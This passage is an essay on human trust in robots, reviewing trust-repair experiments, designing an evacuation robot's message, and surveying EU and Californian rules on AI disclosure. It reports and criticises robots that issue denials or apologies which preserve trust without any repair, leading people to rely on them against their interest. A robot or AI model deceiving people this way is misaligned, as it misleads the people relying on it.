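In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. After a failed delivery, average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, regaining 44% of the loss. After a failed count, trust regained 38% of the loss following the same display. The robot had not improved in either case. Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. Ratings of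 the robot's warmth recovered more than ratings of its competence, which is reassuring because an apology is weak evidence of competence.

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had 16 people send simulated robots to deliver medicines in a hospital. Participants could let a robot deliver alone or steer it themselves. After each failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers used a statistical model to infer from people's choices whether their trust was high or low.

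| Message after a failure | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial looks like the best way to protect trust, but the scoring made that trust expensive. A successful solo delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. The robots succeeded 75% of the time, so letting one deliver alone earned an average of

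0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points.

People would have scored more by steering every time, though this took more effort. When trust was high, they let the robot go alone in at least 91% of cases, compared with about half when trust was low. The messages that best preserved trust therefore encouraged people to let the robot go alone, which scored fewer points.

Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that hide a robot's fault, but even a truthful excuse can mislead. If a quarter of a robot's deliveries fail because the hospital supplies wrong room numbers, the robot isn't to blame, but those patients still don't get their medicine.

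Trust repair is appropriate when people have lost trust in a robot that did nothing wrong. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game in which their robot partner refused to help because it was busy getting someone out. Trust roughly halved at first, whether the robot said only "I'm busy" or gave the real reason. By the end of the game, trust had returned to 7.89 out of 10 among players who heard the reason and 6.21 among the others. But the players couldn't see the person being helped, so a false excuse would probably have worked just as well.

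Other work suggests that trust repair has limits. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three failures, no strategy fully restored people's belief in a robot's ability or integrity. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust drops especially sharply when a robot breaks a promise. Both effects protect people from trusting a robot that keeps apologising and failing. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective repair after moral violations, but like an apology, it doesn't show that anyone has fixed the fault.

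A robot's apology shouldn't change a person's trust if a faulty robot would apologise in the same words as a repaired one, because by Bayes' rule the apology is then no evidence of repair. A better message would be true only of a repaired robot, such as that it has passed a test on the task it failed. Until the robot passes such a test, the operator should keep it off that task.

### Making authority visible

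People cannot tell from any of these measures whether a robot has any right to give orders. To judge that, they need to know who operates it, what it may order, whether an order is binding, how to verify the order and how to reach a human.

Labelling a robot as an emergency guide isn't enough to make its instructions clear. In *Assessment of Robot Guidance Modalities Conveying Instructions to Humans in Emergency Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard showed 192 people videos of simulated robots giving directions. When the robot had only a fixed sign identifying it as an emergency guide, people understood 18% of its instructions. With a changing sign and two moving arms, they understood 76%. The changing sign alone was clear close up but illegible from far away.

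Confused viewers tended to assume they should follow the robot, although the robots never gave that instruction. A label that makes a robot look official without making its directions clear could therefore lead people to follow a robot that is signaling them to stay where they are.

A better message for an evacuation robot in an imaginary library might begin with these spoken words:

> Fire. Leave now. Take the east stairs, on your left. Sensors show they are clear. If you see smoke there, use another exit.

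The robot's body would carry the rest:

> This is Robot 4 of the Northfield Library fire team. Leaving is mandatory, but the route is advice that wardens and firefighters can overrule. The red button connects you to the control room.

| Part | What it adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Leave now" | The most urgent instruction comes first | Proposal |
| The direction, with an arrow and two moving arms | People can understand it at different distances | Signs and arms tested in videos |
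| "Sensors show they are clear" | A reason based on current information | Other reasons tested in a simulation |
| "If you see smoke there, use another exit" | Permission to act on what they see | Proposal |
| "Northfield Library fire team" | Who operates the robot | Proposal |
| "Leaving is an order. The route is advice." | What is binding and what isn't | Proposal |
| "Wardens and firefighters can overrule it" | Whom to obey if instructions conflict | Proposal |
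| "Robot 4" | A number that people can verify | Proposal |
| The red button | A way to reach a human | Proposal |

The order to leave comes from the library, and the robot only passes it on. The route it gives is advice, because the robot's information may be out of date. The robot should mention its sensors only when it has a recent reading, and otherwise say that nobody has checked the stairs. Without that rule, mentioning the sensors would mean as little as "I know the closest exit" did in the simulation.

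People won't look up a serial number during a fire, so they need a way to verify the robots beforehand. The library could show visitors its robots during drills and list their numbers on its fire notices. An impostor could copy a number, so the library's loudspeakers should also announce which robots are guiding people. The button on the robots has to reach someone who can help, which the button on the police robot in Huntington Park did not.

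### The cost of too little trust

In a real fire, people who hesitate before a correct order may die. No experiment can measure those deaths, but distrust makes people reject more good advice. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, when doctors had low trust in the diagnostic program, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% otherwise.

The cost formula for disagreements between person and robot can show when a safeguard is worthwhile. As before, p is the robot's chance of being right in a disagreement, and a and b are the costs of wrongly following and wrongly ignoring it. Suppose that a safeguard reduces the share of people who follow right instructions by x and the share who follow wrong ones by y. It does more good than harm when

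(1 − p)ay > pbx.

In the clear corridor of the imaginary building, the robot is right in about 84% of disagreements. If following a wrong instruction is as bad as rejecting a right one, a safeguard does more good than harm there only if it deters people from wrong instructions more than five times as strongly as from right ones. A general warning, which makes people equally wary of both, falls far short of that. In the blocked corridor, where the robot is right in only about 10% of disagreements, the same warning would do much more good than harm. A robot should therefore give warnings only where there is reason to doubt its information, such as in a corridor where a sensor has stopped responding.

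Safeguards also take time. A ten-second pause is harmless before someone takes a non-urgent pill, but it could be fatal on a staircase filling with smoke. The spoken part of the library message takes about nine seconds at 150 words a minute, but it gives the direction within the first four, so people can start walking while they listen to the rest.

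## What laws and standards require robots to disclose

The message for the library robot named its operator and separated orders from advice, which is much more than the law requires. In the European Union, an AI-powered robot that talks to people generally has to tell them they are dealing with an AI. The closest American rules mostly prohibit software from posing as a human or a licensed professional.

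### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are interacting with an AI. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The notice must be clear and accessible, and must appear no later than the first interaction. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

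The article doesn't require providers to give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with an AI. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, unless the public can use those systems to report a crime.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and robotic pets among the systems that need a notice. They leave out factory robots that work in closed areas, and simple rule-based replies that don't count as AI. The Harvard robot probably wouldn't have needed a notice, because a hidden person chose its answers from a script. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

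The European Commission reads the exception for obvious cases narrowly, even for robots that look like machines. Visible mechanical parts make the AI more obvious, but a provider can't rely on the exception if the robot may meet children, older people or people with disabilities for whom it is less obvious. This strictness is sensible because a robot's visible motors don't show whether a machine or a person is choosing its words.

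One stated purpose of the notice is to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust, but it seems unlikely to help much with either. Everyone in the staged fire at Georgia Tech knew they were following a robot, but they may have wrongly believed it could lead them out.

The notice would also have done little for Cogo Guebara, who pressed the emergency button on the police robot in Huntington Park. She needed to know that the button didn't reach the police. In the EU, Article 50 requires a robot that uses AI to take crime reports from the public to identify itself as an AI, even if it belongs to the police, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose that an emergency button doesn't reach them.

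### Oversight and automation bias

Article 14 deals with overreliance more directly. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term that appears in the article.

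Requiring a robot's overseer to be able to recognise automation bias only indirectly protects the people who follow the robot. If a guard at a security desk oversees a robot in the lobby, the requirement applies to the guard, but a visitor taking directions from the robot learns nothing about automation bias.

Awareness is also a weak remedy, since warnings didn't stop people from relying too much on the cat-feeding and targeting robots. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. If the hospital assigns a guard ten robots to watch at once, the guard will probably stop checking them closely, however well the manufacturer has explained the danger.

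Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to a working paper from the Council of the EU, the high-risk classification doesn't apply until then either, so no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

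The amendment didn't postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but it gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on generated text, images and sound. A robot's synthetic voice might contain such a mark, but listeners wouldn't notice it.

The table shows how both articles apply to robots like those in the earlier cases, assuming, unless noted otherwise, that the robots run on AI and hold conversations.

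| Robot | Article 50 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist that gives directions | Applies now | Doesn't apply |
| Supervisor that monitors and evaluates workers | Applies now | From 2 December 2027 |
| Robot that decides which emergency patients need care first | Applies now | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical robot whose AI affects safety and needs outside approval | Applies now | From 2 August 2028 |
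| Robot used only for military targeting | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| Robot through which a hidden person speaks | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

Many robots will have more time to comply than these dates suggest. A manufacturer that sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives a company with a nearly finished robot a reason to launch it early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

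### Robots as machines

Most robots with moving parts are also legally machinery. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until then, the directive applies to new robots.

Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt machines that can change their own behaviour and work with some autonomy to respond to people appropriately through words, gestures, facial expressions or movement, according to the copy of the regulation published by Certifico. The machines must also communicate their planned actions to operators in a way that operators can understand. That requirement should help a hospital porter working beside a robot know when it is about to turn left, but it doesn't cover visitors, who aren't operators, or the authority behind a robot's instructions.

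An outside body must also check some machines before they go on sale. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories that need this check, including safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour.

The 2026 amendment took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, so that manufacturers wouldn't face overlapping requirements. The Commission must write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes that the amendment's effect will depend on what those rules contain. It isn't yet clear whether they will mention automation bias.

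Under the amendment, only a short list of the AI Act's articles now applies to high-risk AI in machinery. Article 50 is neither on that list nor among the articles the Commission has to carry over. Read literally, this means that from August 2028 a robot whose AI keeps people safe might not have to identify itself as an AI, while a robot that only chats would still have to. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, and a court could avoid it by treating the robot's conversation software as a separate system, but it would be better for lawmakers to correct the text before 2028.

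### Health-care titles in California

California already had laws against using certain titles and phrases to falsely imply that someone holds a health-care licence. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, lets the licensing boards enforce those laws against companies that develop or deploy AI, whether the words appear in advertising or in the system's output. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the AI's care or advice. Each use of a banned term counts as a separate violation.

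AB 489 covers "a term, letter, or phrase". A robot that introduced itself as a registered nurse would break the law, and so would one with "RN" on its badge. A white coat and a stethoscope might have the same effect on patients, but on a plain reading they aren't terms, letters or phrases. The law also doesn't require robots to disclose anything, so a robot that doesn't claim to have a licence doesn't have to say that it lacks one.

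In 2025, Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental or behavioural health care, and Illinois barred AI from providing therapy. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think it was human. These laws mainly address software that could be mistaken for a person or a therapist, which a robot pointing at a door would not be.

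An older Californian law, AB 3030, is closer to what a patient needs. Since January 2025, health facilities that use generative AI to communicate clinical information to patients have had to say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The law excludes administrative matters such as appointments, so it wouldn't cover directions to an exit.

### Voluntary standards

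Technical standards can be more specific than laws, but a company usually has to follow them only if a law or a contract requires it.

ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for robots that work close to people. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and ISO later drafted a revision for service robots in general. The standard treats a robot's wrong decisions and navigation errors as hazards, which is relevant to a robot guide with an outdated map. But it mainly addresses physical injury, and it doesn't require a robot to identify the organisation it speaks for.

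The 2016 edition of BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, advised designers to make clear that a robot is a robot and not to deceive people through its behaviour or appearance, even unintentionally. It also included the principle that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. This is close to a duty to disclose a robot's authority, but a company could satisfy it by keeping a name in its files, which wouldn't help someone deciding whether to obey the robot. BSI, the British standards body, replaced the 2016 edition in 2023.

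IEEE 7001-2021, the current edition of a standard published by an international engineering association, defines measurable levels of transparency. They run from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the public and accident investigators. At one of the levels for users, a person can ask the robot why it has just done something and get an answer. The standard doesn't set one level that every robot must reach, so a manufacturer could follow it and still tell bystanders very little.

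### A humanoid in a hospital lobby

Suppose a hospital puts a walking humanoid robot in its lobby. The robot has a plastic body with the hospital's logo on its chest, and a language model generates its words. The robot tells a visitor, "Please leave by the east door."

In the EU, the manufacturer of a robot that gives instructions to hospital visitors has to make sure they know it is an AI. These visitors include children and people with dementia, so the manufacturer couldn't safely skip this by arguing that it's obvious. A badge reading "assistant" wouldn't be enough, because the European Commission regards that word on its own as too vague.

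The guidelines also say that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", partly for transparency about delegated authority. This is the closest the EU rules come to requiring the lobby robot to name the hospital. But Article 50 does not require this disclosure, and the guidelines list humanoid robots and agents as separate examples. A robot that was told to clear the lobby and worked out for itself how to do so could reasonably be classed as an agent, but one that only answered questions about the building might not be.

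The duty also falls on the provider, usually the manufacturer, which may not know which hospital will buy the robot. A sensible manufacturer would design the robot not to start work until the buyer had entered the name of the organisation the robot speaks for.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the robot identify itself as an AI? | Must it say whom it speaks for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | In force in the EU | Yes | No |
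| EU guidelines on agents | Published, not binding | Yes | Yes, if it counts as an agent |
| Article 14 | Postponed | No | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No | No |
| AB 489 | In force in California | No, but it can't imply that it has a licence | No |
| ISO 13482 | Voluntary | No | No |
| BS 8611 | Voluntary | It should be clear that it is a robot | People should be able to find out who is responsible |
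| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | No fixed duty | No fixed duty |

No binding rule in the table clearly requires the robot to say on whose authority it speaks, and none requires it to tell the visitor whether "please leave by the east door" is an order. It could well be one, since a hospital can usually decide which doors visitors use and may have delegated that authority to the robot. But the visitor can't tell whether the hospital's managers chose the east door or the language model made it up. Whether a police robot's order is binding depends instead on traffic and policing law.

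From August 2028, the amended AI Act might treat a robot's AI as high-risk if the manufacturer intends the robot to guide people out of a fire and the machine also needs an outside assessment. Such a robot is meant to reduce a risk to people, and a wrong direction could injure someone. By contrast, the Act doesn't treat AI as a safety component if it only assists users in ways unrelated to safety, which fits ordinary directions.

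The notice doesn't have to delay an evacuation. A sign on the robot's chest can identify it to most people before it speaks. For visitors who can't see the sign, the robot could add "This is the hospital's AI robot" straight after the direction, which takes about two and a half seconds at 150 words a minute.

### Does the law need a specific duty?

Existing law covers much of the harm. Since 2024, a US federal rule has forbidden anyone engaged in commerce to pose as a business or government body, or to falsely claim a connection with one. EU consumer law forbids companies to mislead customers about the main features of a service. The FTC acted against DoNotPay without a special law on robot lawyers. A hospital visitor whom a faulty robot sends down a broken staircase may be able to sue the hospital or the manufacturer. The revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products put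 on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product.

People who think these laws are enough can also point out that impostors would ignore a new duty to name an organisation, or exploit it. The Harvard robot got in more easily when it claimed to work for a delivery company. If every robot had to name an organisation, people might get used to accepting the name without checking it, which would increase misplaced trust.

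That is a serious objection to a duty only to name an organisation. But existing laws mostly apply after a misleading claim or harm, and a robot can mislead people without either. The robot in Huntington Park really did work for the police, and a hospital robot that invents an instruction may still correctly state where it works. Compensation is also little use to a visitor who has a few seconds to decide whether to go through a door.

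A duty to give proof would be more useful, because people could then learn something from its absence. Suppose that one robot in 1,000 is an impostor, and that 90% of impostors can't show a credential that people can check. If only 30% of genuine robots carry one, a robot without it is hardly more suspicious than any other, and the chance that it is an impostor is still only about 0.13%. If the law gets 98% of genuine robots to carry one, the chance rises to

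(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.3%.

That is more than 40 times the original figure, and high enough to justify keeping a locked door shut. The numbers are invented. The effect depends on nearly all genuine robots carrying the credential, which voluntary standards are unlikely to achieve.

The technology to check a robot's identity and permissions partly exists. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets, which store electronic proofs of identity, could confirm who an AI agent is and what it has permission to do. A hospital could put a code on its robot for visitors to scan with their phones. Few visitors would scan it, but a receptionist or a guard could use it to check a robot that nobody recognised.

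A reasonable duty could be short:

A robot that gives instructions to the public must show who operates it and carry a credential that people can check. If asked, it must say whether an instruction is binding and how to reach a human. It must not use a uniform, title or button that suggests powers or services it does not have.

Regulators could limit this duty to robots in places open to the public, since a family knows who owns the robot in its home. They should also apply it when a person is speaking through the robot, a case Article 50 doesn't appear to cover. The duty's last sentence would have applied to the emergency button in Huntington Park, and it would close the gap AB 489 leaves for a robot in a white coat.
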